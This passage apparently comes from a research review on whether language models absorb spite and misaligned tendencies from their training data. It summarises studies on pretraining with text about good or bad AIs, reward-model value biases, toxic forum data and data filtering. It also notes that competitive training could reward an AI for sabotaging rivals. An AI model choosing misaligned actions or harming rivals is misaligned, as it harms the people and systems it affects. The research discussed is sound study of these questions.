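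Models can also learn directly from records of what people chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on human choices in psychology experiments. These records avoid the selection that happens when people decide what to write about, but they include the distortions of the laboratory, where offering people a way to do harm can suggest that they use it.

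A model can also predict a choice correctly without identifying the motive. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's success in predicting choices shows that it resembles human thinking, and suggests that other methods might match its results without explaining anything. This objection is especially strong for spite, because a model that correctly predicted which Czech students would burn money would not show which of them were spiteful and which were returning harm they expected from others.

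### Does later training matter more?

Several findings suggest that the effects of pretraining persist after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained with text about good AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model pretrained on an ordinary corpus.

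Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when the researchers trained both on identical human judgments. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that systematic errors of judgment were more alike in models with the same pretraining than in models with the same later instruction training. But Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining text, so these comparisons don't show that the text is responsible.

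Other results support the importance of later training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that, during post-training, learning from example answers gave models strong values that persisted. Training on people's preferences could override those values, but only when the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different ones. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on an ordinary corpus. Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

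In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with hostile text written by people. They trained small models on C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The toxicity scores below come from one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 41 | 50 |
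| After training on preferred answers | 39 | 27 |
| After weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36 | 16 |

The forum text made the model more toxic before any correction, but also easier to correct. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model forming a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training could suppress. With steering, the benefit was largest when forum text made up about 10 percent of the training data, and it shrank beyond that.

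If spite works in the same way, removing it from a corpus could leave a model less able to recognize it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering made later training easier, but it filtered out knowledge, such as medicine. Its explanation is that a model can easily learn to refuse a subject it has hardly seen, whereas judging whether a remark is toxic is harder. Spite is more like toxicity than like medicine, because the same words can be spiteful or harmless depending on why someone uses them.

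In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite broadly enough to include revenge. They think a general wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans, but a wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. The Czech experiment fits this, since reciprocal students far outnumbered spiteful ones. A model that imitates people is therefore more likely to pick up vengefulness than unprovoked spite, and it may also pick up people's justifications for revenge.

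Imitation is one of the four routes to spite that Macé and colleagues describe. Developers might also train several AI systems against one another and keep the one with the highest score. This would reward harming rivals, much as a tournament prize rewards sabotage, even if the training text contained no spite. Macé and colleagues suggest judging such systems by their own results rather than their rank, in addition to filtering the human examples they learn from.
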